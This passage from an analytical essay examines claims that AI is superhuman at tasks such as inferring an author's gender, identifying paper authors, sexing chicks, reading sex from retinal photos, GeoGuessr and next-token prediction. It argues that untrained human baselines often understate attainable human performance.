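where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With a pair, the judge picks whichever text gives the higher number. The difference between the two impressions averages d', but because both of them vary, its standard deviation is √2 instead of 1. The accuracy is then

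Φ(d'/√2).

The same ability produces higher accuracy on pairs than on single texts. An accuracy of 80% on pairs corresponds to a d' of 1.19 and an accuracy of about 72% on single texts, while 60% on pairs corresponds to a d' of 0.36 and about 57% on single texts.

The table below uses these formulas to fill in results for the format each study didn't test. It includes a classifier that Schler and colleagues built in 2006 for the Blog Authorship Corpus. Given whole blogs, averaging about 35 posts each, the classifier identified the author's gender correctly roughly 80% of the time.

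| Judge | Text per author | Single authors | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' average answer, Burger and colleagues | 22 tweets on average | 60.4% | about 65% (converted) |
| Classifier, same study | 22 tweets on average | 75.5% | about 84% (converted) |
| Average player, Nguyen and colleagues | 20 to 40 tweets | 71% | about 78% (converted) |
| Program, same study | 20 to 40 tweets | 69% | about 76% (converted) |
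| Annotators' average rating, Flekova and colleagues | 20 tweets | 75.7% | about 84% (converted) |
| Classifier, same study | up to 100 tweets | 82.9% | about 91% (converted) |
| Classifier, Schler and colleagues | whole blog | about 80% | about 88% (converted) |
| Freelancers, Wen and colleagues | one post | about 57% (converted) | 60% |
| Language model, Wen and colleagues | one post | about 72% (converted) | 79.7% |

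The accuracy of the conversions depends on how well the bell curves fit. Suppose 30% of posts give the author away, say by mentioning "my husband", and the rest contain no clue. A perfect judge would be right on 65% of single posts, guessing on the other 70% and getting half of those right. In a pair, at least one post gives the answer away 51% of the time, so the same judge would score about 75%, while the formula predicts 71%. Real posts presumably fall between this example and the bell curves, with some giveaways and many weak hints.

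### Was the task already "superhuman"?

If untrained annotators are the standard, a machine was superhuman at this task by 2011. Burger and colleagues' classifier scored 15 points higher than their workers' average answer on single users. In 2025, the language model's lead over the five freelancers was also about 15 points when converted to single posts. If a lead of that size makes a model "strongly superhuman", the 2011 classifier, which added up weights for strings such as "haha" and "<3", was strongly superhuman too. The 2025 model was new in needing no labelled examples, whereas the classifier learned from about 147,000 labelled users.

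The 2016 annotators' scores make both claims look weaker. Individually, the annotators scored 75.7%, about the same as the 2011 classifier, though on different samples of tweets. Their accuracy would convert to about 84% on pairs, above the language model's 79.7%. These results suggest that 60% is a poor estimate of what ordinary people can do when someone checks that they are paying attention. They don't show that the annotators would have beaten the model on blog posts, because 20 tweets may reveal more about a person than one post does.

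The 2006 blog classifier is harder to compare with human readers. It scored 80%, the same as the language model, but it classified individual authors and had roughly 35 times as much text for each. The natural human comparison would be people who had read the whole blog, and none of these experiments tested such readers.

### How much the text gives away

More text clearly improves accuracy. The 2011 classifier guessed a user's gender correctly 67.8% of the time from one random tweet and 75.5% of the time from all of the user's tweets. Its accuracy was 89.1% with the user's full name alone, and 92.0% with the full name, screen name, self-description and tweets together. A score for guessing gender is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what information the judge had.

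Topic also affects how well a result carries over to other texts. Chen, Roth and Falenska (2024), in *What Can Go Wrong in Authorship Profiling*, trained several classifiers on the same blog corpus, again joining all of each blogger's posts. The best two of the main types scored 76% and 79% on other bloggers from the corpus. When the same two were trained on online conversations instead, their accuracy on the blogs fell to 57% and 69%. In the conversations, the classifier tended to mistake men who wrote about shoes and handbags for women. Chen and colleagues also cite a survey in which published accuracies range from 52% to 91%.

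A classifier trained on one set of blogs is harder to compare with people because it learns what men and women happened to write about on that site in that year. The annotators have a lifetime of general experience but no knowledge of the site. The classifiers trained on conversations also lack that knowledge, and their scores are much closer to an ordinary person's.

The best possible accuracy is unknown, but the Twitter studies offer hints. Even with about 210 guesses per user, the Dutch players' vote was wrong about the gender of 32 of the 200 users (16%), because the same tweets misled most of the players. One of these users was a 16-year-old boy who sent hearts and affectionate messages, and 77% of players took him for a girl. He mostly talked to female friends on Twitter and may have picked up their style.

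The program was also wrong about 21 of those 32 users. This is worse than chance, which suggests that their tweets resemble the other gender's. Nguyen and colleagues argue that language reflects a person's social identity, which a binary label captures only roughly. They therefore question whether programs can do much better from text alone, though they don't treat the crowd's score as an upper limit.

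The 2016 figures support the same conclusion. The annotators' vote and the classifier disagreed on 13.6% of users, and their separate error rates imply that both were wrong on roughly 9%. A simple formula combining the two scored 87.7%, better than either alone. So the best possible accuracy on those users was probably at least 87.7%, and neither the annotators nor the classifier had used all the information in the tweets. None of this establishes the best possible accuracy for a single blog post, which could be much lower.

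The ceiling can also change as writing habits change. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that classifiers guessed "male" slightly more often after language models rewrote people's texts. The blogs in the 2025 experiment date from 2004, long before people could use chatbots to edit their posts, so a judge who did well on them might do worse on today's blogs.

### Guessing who wrote a scientific paper

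Language models can infer much more than gender. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes research in which they infer a writer's age, income and location from text more accurately and on a larger scale than older programs. It also notes a lack of real-world data for testing this. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) adds that such leaks can build up over repeated conversations with a chatbot. The extreme case is identifying the author by name, which a study from August 2026 tested by comparing models with people who knew the subject.

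Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, studied the system many journals and conferences use to hide the names of authors and reviewers from each other. They asked 20 graduate researchers with several years' experience in machine learning and related fields to each read the titles and abstracts of five machine-learning papers. For each paper, participants ranked five names by how likely each was to be an author. One was a real author, normally the last one listed, and the other four were researchers on similar topics. Participants ranked the real author first in only 11% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

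The rest of the human results are below chance as well:

| | True author first | In top two | In top three | In top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Graduate researchers | 11% | 23% | 41% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42% | 62% | 76% | 88% |

With 100 independent guesses, a score of 11 or lower would happen by chance about 1% of the time. Either something led the participants away from the right name, perhaps a preference for famous researchers, or the scoring method lowered their score.

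The scoring is a plausible cause. Participants gave each candidate a confidence score instead of ranking the names, and Gloire and Mitra turned the scores into shares of the total and then into ranks. If someone gives several candidates the same score, the ranks depend on how the researchers break ties, which the paper doesn't explain. The paper also doesn't mention the 20% chance level.

The paper also reports how many top candidates it took to reach 30% of a participant's total confidence, which gives an idea of how common ties might have been. The average was 1.30. The top two of five candidates always have at least 40% of the confidence, so the number for each participant must be one or two. In about 30% of cases, then, no candidate had as much as 30%. These participants spread their scores almost evenly, and many may have given every candidate the same score.

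Suppose the scoring put the true author last in all of those cases, and participants guessed at random in the other 70%. The true author would then come first 14% of the time, in the top two 28% of the time, in the top three 42% and in the top four 56%. These figures are fairly close to the reported 11%, 23%, 41% and 61%. This is only a reconstruction, and real mistakes may have contributed, but the participants could well have been at about chance level instead of far below it.

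The models had to rank the candidates and give confidence scores, so ties were less of a problem for them. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, ranked the true author first in 42% of cases. Meta's Llama 3 70B did so in 40%, or 37% when the researchers used a different database to find rival candidates with more similar interests. Qwen's score rose to 69% when the rivals came from unrelated fields. Much of the skill is evidently knowing who works on what. Gloire and Mitra needed models trained before the papers came out, so both models are old by 2026 standards.

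Scores with five candidates can't be compared directly with scores on pairs, but the rankings let us convert between them without assuming normal distributions. The average of the four percentages in a row of the table is the chance that the true author ranks above a randomly chosen rival. Qwen's average is 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. By this measure, Qwen is less accurate at picking the author of an abstract than the 2025 model was at picking the man's blog post, even though 42% against 11% looks like a more impressive win.

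The models seem to have beaten these participants, scoring 42%, twice the chance level, while the participants scored at chance or below. But chance is a very low standard, and any program with a little relevant knowledge would beat it. The participants were experts in machine learning but had no particular reason to know the work of the five people on the list. Gloire and Mitra acknowledge that senior scholars who know a research community well might do better. Someone reviewing a paper in their own specialty often knows the likely authors personally, and anyone else could look up five names in a few minutes.

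## How far training moves people on obscure tasks

Most of the people in these experiments had never practised the task, so their scores are only a lower bound on attainable human performance. We can't tell from the scores how close that bound is. One way to find out is to look at obscure tasks on which people were later trained. Three examples are telling male chicks from female ones, telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the eye, and working out where in the world a street scene is.

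### Sexing day-old chicks

Egg producers have no use for male chicks and want to remove them before paying to feed them. But a rooster's comb appears only about a month after hatching, and for centuries nobody knew how to tell the sexes apart sooner. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) reports that the Japanese discovered a visible difference in the late 1920s. They demonstrated their method in Canada in 1934, and schools for chick sexers opened in Washington and California the same year.

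A chick sexer opens the bird's vent and looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead. Professionals sort up to 1,000 chicks an hour and get over 98% right. The five professionals Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed estimated that they had needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and about three years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4%. They were relying on memory, but hatcheries kept careful records because they paid by results. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid a cent for each correctly sorted chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake.

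To see how much of this skill novices could pick up quickly, Biederman watched and interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. The man circled the important part on a set of pictures, and the researchers worked out that the bump bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. They then showed 18 pictures, nine of each sex, to 36 students and academics with no experience of the task. Before trying again, about half of them spent around a minute reading a one-page sheet that explained where to look and which shapes to look for. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. Those who tried again without the sheet went from 59% to 54%, so the improvement didn't come from seeing the pictures twice.

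The novices started at 60%, almost exactly where the freelancers did on blog posts, though the novices judged the chick pictures one at a time, which is harder than judging pairs. The sheet raised their d', the distance between the two bell curves, from about 0.5 to about 2.0. The freelancers would need a smaller increase, from 0.36 to 1.19, to match the language model.

The five professionals scored only 72% on the same pictures, well below the novices who had read the sheet. The pictures came from articles of 1940 and 1941 that set out to illustrate rare and difficult types, so the result doesn't show that a minute's reading is worth more than the professionals' 24 years on the job. Weighting each picture by how common its type is raises the professionals' score to 84% and the instructed novices' to 90%. Photographs also rule out a useful technique, varying the pressure on a live chick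 to see how the bump changes. One picture made a hollow look like a bulge, and all five professionals got it wrong. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their novices could match professionals on real birds, since the job also takes skilled hands.

A program that scored 80% on these 18 pictures would therefore have beaten both untrained people and full-time professionals, though its score would still be far below the professionals' usual 98%. A trained baseline can also mislead if the test takes away something the experts normally rely on.

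The professionals had learned by sorting live birds while experts checked their work, and none could remember seeing a simple diagram. Horsey (2002) notes in *The art of chicken sexing* that expert sexers often claim to have no idea how they decide. So even in a trade with its own schools and decades of experience, the teaching may have been much slower than it needed to be. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of the rare types would shorten the years sexers spend waiting to come across them.

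### Telling a patient's sex from the retina

Doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. In 2018, Poplin and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell a patient's sex from such a photograph, which doctors had never had a reason to try. According to *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020), doctors were immediately interested, but two years later nobody had replicated the result.

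Researchers usually report these networks' performance as an AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen man's photograph a more "male" score than a randomly chosen woman's, so it equals accuracy in a forced choice between two photographs. Poplin and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.97, or 97% accuracy on pairs. By the bell-curve formula, that is about 91% on single photographs.

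Other networks have done less well. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) reports 86.5% accuracy on single photographs from its own data source and 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.80 in a mixed population of patients, the same as the language model's accuracy on pairs of blog posts. So the score people would have to beat depends a good deal on which patients are in the photographs.

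Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, then tried teaching the task to people. They trained their own network and used pictures of what it responded to as a source of ideas about how men's and women's retinas differ. They taught the resulting features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance, and no better than 31 non-experts. Afterwards they did much better, with an effect size of 2.63.

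An effect size (also written d, but unrelated to d') is the average gain divided by a measure of how much scores vary. A value of 2.63 is very large by the standards of psychology, but it doesn't imply high accuracy. On a test of 100 photographs, the scores of people who were all guessing would vary by about five points through luck alone. If scores varied only that much, an effect of 2.63 would mean a gain of about 13 points, from 50% to 63%. If they varied by ten points, it would mean a rise to 76%. An accuracy of 63% would be well below that of any of the networks above, while 76% would be close to the weaker ones. The effect size shows that the doctors learned something real, but not how large the remaining gap is.

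Other work confirms that there are features people could look for. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that women's retinas are slightly greener and bluer in photographs than men's, with a more oval optic disc (the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and one artery closer to the centre of vision. A simple statistical formula that combined such measurements had an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. A person who took the measurements by hand and applied the formula could presumably do about as well, though few would count that as judging a retina by eye.

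These results also show how easily people can mistake an untrained baseline for a limit on human ability. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) describes a patient's sex as visible to AI but not to the expert human eye, and *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* describes it as undetectable by ophthalmologists above chance. Both descriptions fit the doctors only before their training, when they were novices at this task despite their expertise in eye disease.

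### Placing a photograph on the map

In the online game GeoGuessr, players see a scene from Google Street View and guess its location on a map. Closer guesses earn more points, up to 5,000 per location. *DeepGeo* (2018) compared a neural network with human players over five games of ten locations each. The people could turn the view but not move around. They got between 0% and 30% of the locations right, averaging 10%. The best version of the network averaged 26% and won four of the five games. Anyone using these players as the standard could easily have called the network superhuman.

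But GeoGuessr had attracted 65 million players by 2023, and some of them have become extremely good. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes the top players as "orders of magnitudes better" than the people who were compared with a machine in a 2018 study. People had little reason to develop this skill before the game existed. Without it, researchers might still be comparing their programs with people who get one location in ten right.

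Haas and colleagues built PIGEON, a system that could beat even the top GeoGuessr players. It divides the world into areas that mostly follow political boundaries, estimates which areas a scene is likely to be in, then looks for the most similar known locations within them. It was trained on 100,000 GeoGuessr locations, with four pictures of each, and got partial credit for choosing an area near the right one. On 5,000 new locations, half of its guesses were within about 44 kilometres, and it named the right country 92% of the time.

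Haas and colleagues entered PIGEON in 458 matches against players who didn't know they were facing a program. On average, its guesses were closer than those of the Champion Division, the top 0.01% of players. It also won all six games against one of the world's leading professionals. An evenly matched opponent would have had a 1 in 64 chance of doing that, so PIGEON was very probably better than this professional. This result is much stronger than the one from 2018 because the losing side had trained for years.

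General-purpose language models have since played the game too, though they weren't built for it. OpenAI's o3 beat a master-level player even when the photographs carried false location data, according to the title of a 2025 post by Patterson listed in the *'truesight (stylometry)' directory* on the writer Gwern's website. Master is a high rank, but it is below the Champion Division.

Against the very best players, a more recent test went the other way. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, gave 23 models 42 rounds from the finals of the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr World Cup. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, compared with 4,770 for the human finalists. In this scoring system, a guess that is d kilometres away earns

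5000 × exp(−10d / 14,917)

points, so these averages correspond to errors of about 207 and 70 kilometres.

The human score favors the humans because it takes the better of the two finalists' guesses in each round. A single player would have reached it only by being closer every time. The finalists could place their guess on a map, whereas the models had to state coordinates. But the finalists had one minute per round, while the models could take up to 40 steps to turn, zoom and move. Mao and colleagues call the human score a reference point, not a matched comparison.

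The rules also affected the models' scores a great deal. Across all 23 models, 46% of the attempts at championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model ran out of steps or declined to guess. When Mao and colleagues took away the ability to move, Claude Opus 4.8 rose to 4,646 points, which corresponds to an error of about 110 kilometres. The remaining gap of 124 points is about the size of the uncertainty in the model's score, so a fair match between this model and one finalist could plausibly go either way.

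GeoGuessr's champions also provide a different kind of evidence from the chick experiment, because they are a tiny fraction of an enormous number of players and their scores reflect talent as well as practice. Those scores are appropriate evidence of attainable human performance, meaning the best that people could do, but they are a poor guide to how much five ordinary freelancers would gain from a course.

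### When practice should help

Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgement, and Klein, who studied the skilled intuition of firefighters and nurses, spent several years trying to work out when to trust an expert. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) conclude that real skill requires valid cues, meaning features with a stable relationship to the right answer, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

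The cues don't have to be perfect. Poker's are good enough, because skill reliably improves a player's chances even though good players lose many hands. People also don't have to be able to describe the cues, as the chick sexers show. But experience doesn't help when there are no cues to learn. Kahneman and Klein cite Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, in which highly educated specialists were no better than untrained newspaper readers at predicting events years ahead. On a task like that, untrained people may already do as well as anyone can.

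Feedback can also mislead. In one of their examples, an early twentieth-century doctor seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions usually came true.

The three tasks fit the theory fairly well:

| Task | Valid cues | How people got feedback or instruction |
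|---|---|---|
| Sexing chicks | The shape of one small bump | Experts checked trainees' work, and sexers cut open doubtful birds |
| Sex from the retina | Colour, the shape of the optic disc, the position of an artery | Researchers taught doctors the features |
| Placing a photograph | Road markings, signs, buildings, plants | The game shows the true location after each guess |

The ophthalmologists are the most instructive case. They had looked at retinas throughout their careers, usually knowing whether the patient was a man or a woman, and they still did no better than chance at telling the two apart. They had all the information needed to learn the cues, but evidently that experience was not enough without practice at guessing and then finding out if they were right.

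Kahneman and Klein also expect machines to keep an advantage on tasks where the cues are weak and numerous. People are good at finding simple, reliable cues if they get enough feedback, but a statistical formula is more likely to detect weak ones, and it applies them in the same way every time. In a review of 136 studies that compared human judgement with formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine, the formulas did better in 63, the people in 8, and there was no clear difference in the other 65.

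Inconsistency accounts for much of the human disadvantage. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg then built a formula to imitate each clinician. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same rules without varying from day to day.

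### What this predicts for an author's gender

Blog posts meet the first condition. Classifiers have identified authors' gender well above chance for twenty years, and the language model scored 79.7%, so a pair of single posts often contains enough information to judge by. Daily life doesn't meet the second condition, because readers usually either see the author's name before they start or never find out who wrote the text, so they rarely make a guess and have it checked. Like the ophthalmologists, they have a lot of relevant experience but almost no practice at the task.

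The theory therefore predicts that people would improve if they practised with the answers, but none of the experiments on author gender described so far put readers through a proper course of practice. The closest is the Dutch Twitter game, whose players got feedback but didn't improve. Few of them played for long, and the chick sexers needed months to reach 95%, so this doesn't rule out slower learning. But it is evidence against a quick improvement from feedback alone.

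A sheet of instructions might not help people judge an author's gender as much as it helped novices sex chicks, either. Biederman and Shiffrar argue that people readily learn differences of kind, such as whether an outline bulges or dips, but are much worse at judging differences of degree, such as how strongly it curves. Sexing chicks depends largely on one difference of kind. The novices didn't know where to look, and they could learn that from a minute's reading. Judging an author's gender depends on many small differences in how often men and women mention things. People already know most of these cues but, like the annotators in the 2016 Twitter study, give them too much weight. They would still have to learn how much weight each cue deserves, and formulas weight cues more accurately than people do.

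There is still good reason to expect some improvement. Voting raised those annotators' accuracy by ten points, so many of each person's mistakes must have come from their own quirks and lapses. Practice with feedback might remove some of these, though probably nobody would become as reliable as the vote. Based on this evidence, I expect a moderate gain on blog posts, but it is unclear whether that would close a 20-point gap.

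### How much practice has the model had?

Pretraining gives a language model a vast amount of practice, since it covers far more blog posts than any person has read, including many by authors who mention their gender. Comparing the model with untrained freelancers therefore looks like comparing an expert with beginners. There is no obvious unit for measuring training, so it is hard to correct for this by giving people the same amount.

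| Learner | What the learner practised on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Novice chick sexer | Four sketches and a minute's reading | 84% on difficult pictures |
| Professional chick sexer | About a million chicks a year | 99.4% at best, on live chicks |
| Poplin and colleagues' network | 1,779,020 retinal photographs | AUC of 0.97 |
| Network in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* | About 3,300 retinal photographs, after a million ordinary pictures | AUC less than 20% lower |
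| PIGEON | 400,000 street pictures, after 400 million captioned pictures | Half of guesses within about 44 km |

Comparing people and networks by the number of examples they learned from gives odd results. A professional sexer handles more chicks in two years than Poplin and colleagues' network had photographs, while the novices needed only four sketches. But those sketches distilled what the researchers had learned from a man who had sexed 55 million chicks, and it is unclear whether his chicks should count as the novices' practice. Pretraining raises the same difficulty. *Learning from few examples* (2022) describes a network that learned to classify sex from about 2,500 retinal photographs, but it had already learned to recognise everyday objects from a large collection of other pictures, and the ophthalmologists likewise had a lifetime of visual experience.

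A person cannot read as many words as a language model is trained on. Someone who read for eight hours a day at 250 words a minute would get through about two billion words in 50 years. Language models learn from trillions, and each trillion would take more than 450 such lifetimes. Matching training hours instead would give the person far less material than the model, since a computer can process in a day what would take a person centuries.

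Cost seems a more practical measure, but a single pretraining budget covers thousands of abilities. The whole budget would pay for many readers to study guessing gender full-time for years, but if we count only that task's small share, a few minutes of practice might be a fair match.

Comparing how fast people and models learn requires a common unit of training. But "superhuman" usually describes performance, so people and models don't need equal amounts of training. Chess engines are superhuman even though they have played more practice games than any grandmaster could. Pretraining helps explain how the language model became good at guessing gender, but we can't infer from it how good people could become. To find that out, someone would have to teach readers the task and then test them, as Biederman and Shiffrar did for their own task with a sheet of paper and 18 pictures.

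## Predicting the next word: a task built for machines

People constantly anticipate what comes next when they read or listen. Developers train language models on a strict version of this task, in which the model must predict the next *token* (a word or a fragment of a word) from the start of a text. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) gave people the same task and found that even small models did better. The researchers call the models superhuman at it, although people still wrote more coherent text than GPT-2, one of the models in the comparison.

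### Guessing one token at a time

In the first experiment, 60 people played an online game for $30 an hour. They were staff or advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, or members of the Facebook group Bountied Rationality. Each player saw part of a random web page and typed the token they thought most likely to come next. The game then showed the right answer, and the player guessed the next one. Players could not type invisible tokens such as line breaks, so the researchers left those out of the scores.

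The players made 18,530 guesses on web pages from a collection called OpenWebText. The researchers also tested three smaller, openly available models on the Pile, a larger collection used to train them.

| Predictor | Text | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 players | OpenWebText | 29% |
| The 38 players who made at least 50 guesses | OpenWebText | 30% |
| The seven players who made over 500 guesses | OpenWebText | 26% to 32% |
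| GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020 | OpenWebText | 56% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | The Pile | 48% |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | The Pile | 55% |
| GPT-J-6B | The Pile | 58% |

GPT-Neo-125M outscored every player on that player's own texts. It has 125 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain the result, because the three open models did equally well on passages inside and outside their training data. The exact lead is less certain, because the team's original forum post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, gave GPT-3 only 49%.

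Players got feedback after every guess, so the seven most persistent had about five hours of training each. They did no better than the rest, and Shlegeris and colleagues conclude that people don't improve quickly with practice. This evidence is weaker than it looks. With 500 guesses, luck alone can move a score by about four percentage points either way. Each score also appears to cover all of a player's guesses, so someone who rose steadily from 25% to 35% would have been recorded at 30%. Five hours is also very little compared with the months chick sexers needed. Shlegeris and colleagues think that some people might beat GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B with enough practice, but that even the best would be very unlikely to beat much larger models.

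The scoring also gave no credit for understanding the text without predicting the exact word. One reader of the forum post tried the game and got about 20% right. Their near misses included "deserved" where the text had "earned", and "drive" where it had "dedication", so they had evidently followed the meaning.

Players also didn't know how the models' vocabulary splits words into tokens. After reviewers raised this, the researchers rescored the game using only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, and the gap between people and models shrank considerably. Part of the human disadvantage may therefore have come from the unfamiliar way the text was split. But the rescoring also excluded many rare names, which models may predict better because they have read so much, and the paper doesn't separate the two explanations.

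### Perplexity

A language model doesn't just make one guess. It gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 of them for GPT-2, and its training rewards it for giving a high probability to the right one. The usual measure of success is *perplexity*. For each token in a text, take the probability the predictor gave it and calculate −log₂ of that probability, which is the predictor's surprise in bits. If the average surprise is L bits, the perplexity is

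2^L.

Suppose a predictor gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, which average 2, so the perplexity is 4. This means the predictor did as well as someone choosing each time among four equally likely tokens, and a lower perplexity is better. Now suppose a second predictor gives the same first three probabilities but only 1/1,024 to the last token. That token's surprise is 10 bits, which raises the average to 4, so this one overconfident mistake quadruples the perplexity to 16.

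Nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for every word of a text, so in their second experiment Shlegeris and colleagues tried to estimate people's perplexity from simpler answers. Players saw the start of a text and two candidate tokens, one from the real text and one generated by GPT-2 small. They chose one of eleven buttons, from 1% to 99%, to rate how likely one of the candidates was to be real. Of the 54 players, 19 completed a set of 40 questions and 11 completed a set of 80, which gave 1,640 answers. Answering all 120 questions took about half an hour and paid $15.

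The method relies on the fact that probabilities add up to 1. If a language had only three tokens, and a player thought the right one twice as likely as the second and four times as likely as the third, the right one's probability would be 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/4), or 57%. With 50,000 tokens, the researchers had to estimate that sum from a small sample. Their formula is

h(y) ≈ 1 / average of [r(x, y) / g(x)],

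where y is the right token, x is a token generated by GPT-2, g(x) is the probability GPT-2 gave to x, and r(x, y) is how many times likelier the player thinks x is than y. Dividing by g(x) corrects for the fact that GPT-2 generates some tokens more often than others.

Using GPT-2 created another problem. A player could do well by asking which token looked machine-made, and someone who thought GPT-2's choices were indistinguishable from real text would always answer 50%. To counter this, the researchers weighted the reward by GPT-2's probabilities. Under this rule, players maximize their expected reward by answering as if they didn't know where the wrong token came from. This works only if they understand the scoring and play perfectly, which the paper calls a questionable assumption. Some players found the scoring hard to follow.

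By this measure, people did worse than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters and twelve layers of processing. In the first version of the paper, Shlegeris and colleagues concluded that people did worse even than a toy model with two layers.

### How much the method matters

The estimate is very sensitive to confident mistakes. Suppose a player makes ten comparisons for one piece of text, and GPT-2 gives 5% to the right token and 5% to each wrong one. If the player gives the right token 90% every time, its estimated probability is 45%. If the player does so nine times but gives it 1% on the tenth, the estimate falls to 0.5%. If they had pressed the 10% button on that tenth comparison instead, the estimate would have been 5%. Choosing between two neighbouring buttons once therefore changes the result tenfold, although the player picked the right token nine times out of ten in both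 cases.

The small number of samples biases the result in the opposite direction, because with too few comparisons the formula tends to miss the rare large ratios and make any predictor look better than it is. When the researchers tested the formula on models whose true perplexity they knew, it was up to half a bit too favourable with about 40 samples per text, and they had only about ten per text from people. They accepted this error because the gap between people and models was much larger than half a bit. They also assumed that everyone has the same probabilities in mind, an assumption the forum post calls dubious.

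Shlegeris and colleagues also rounded the models' answers to the same eleven buttons, then repeated the comparison with only five or three possible answers. The models' perplexity rose a lot as the answers became coarser, while the human figure hardly changed. So much of the models' advantage in this game came from fine distinctions between probabilities, such as 90% and 99%, which people apparently couldn't use well.

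A reader who played the 40-question version reported scoring 747 points, against 755 for GPT-2 small, 866 for GPT-2 medium and −55 for the two-layer model. This reader said the hard part was deciding exactly how confident to be, and that they lost most of their points by answering 10% or 90% when 1% or 99% would have been right. Another reader scored 175 against the two-layer model's 921. These scores come only from people who chose to report them, but they suggest that the pooled human figure covers people of very different ability.

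Other ways of estimating human perplexity give different answers. A 2020 presentation by Omohundro put people at about 12 and GPT-3 at 20.5, which would make people much better at predicting the next word. According to Shlegeris and colleagues, the 12 came from a study in which people rated how human various sentences sounded. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings of some weak language models and extended it far beyond the data to get a "human" value. Shlegeris and colleagues reasonably reject this figure.

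Around 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used human guesses to estimate that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. At 4.5 characters per token, that is 2.7 to 5.85 bits per token, or a perplexity between about 7 and 60. GPT-Neo-125M scores about 29 on the Pile and GPT-J-6B about 12, both within that range, so Shannon's estimate doesn't show whether people predict better or worse than either model. Shannon also used different texts and had a different aim. As Matthew Barnett pointed out in a comment on the forum post, Shannon used people to estimate how predictable English would be to an ideal predictor. Barnett also cited a later measurement of people on Shannon's text, which gave a higher figure than Shannon's and agreed with the new result.

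### Performance and competence

A test can hide ability, so cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, what a person, animal or machine knows, from *performance*, what it does when tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains this distinction, which comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They know about gravity but lack the motor control to show it. Removing an obstacle like this can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees can't form the sounds of English, so researchers taught one of them sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered its grammar.

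Firestone mainly uses the distinction to defend machines, whose strange errors may come from the way researchers test them. In next-token prediction, the test may instead understate people's ability. A commenter on the forum post argued that the brain constantly predicts language but has no direct way to report those predictions. The commenter compared testing people with this game to attaching GPT-3 to a robot body, asking it to play by looking at a screen and moving a mouse, and concluding from its failure that it can't predict text.

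The argument has some force for the second experiment, where people had to turn a feeling of likelihood into a calibrated percentage. It has less for the first, because typing a word is an ordinary thing for a person to do. The chimpanzee is a reminder that an ability may fail to appear because it isn't there. If we credit people with an ability that no test has revealed, no test could show that a machine is better than they are. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring animals and machines against an inflated idea of human competence.

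Another commenter gave a good reason to doubt that the hidden ability exists in the required form. People need to predict the gist of what someone will say and their mood, but they rarely need to know whether the next word will be "earned" or "deserved". Perplexity depends heavily on such choices, so the brain could predict meaning better than GPT-3 even if no part of it could match GPT-3's perplexity.

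### Would a fairer format close the gap?

Firestone recommends giving machines human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, or adapting the task to suit each. Rounding the models' answers gives them a human-like limit, and it narrowed the gap. Scoring people on whole words, which could count as adapting the task, also narrowed it.

Psychologists already have a more natural format, the cloze task, in which many people each supply the next word of a text. If 40 out of 100 say "dog", the group's probability for "dog" is 40%, and nobody has to state a percentage. *The human unlikeness of neural language models in next-word prediction* compared three language models with cloze answers. The models' predictions were close to people's, but gave too little probability to the words people guessed. This comparison measures how closely the models resemble people, not which of them predicts better,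 since people often guess a word that the author didn't write. Cloze answers are also awkward for calculating perplexity, because if nobody guesses the right word, its probability is zero and the perplexity is infinite.

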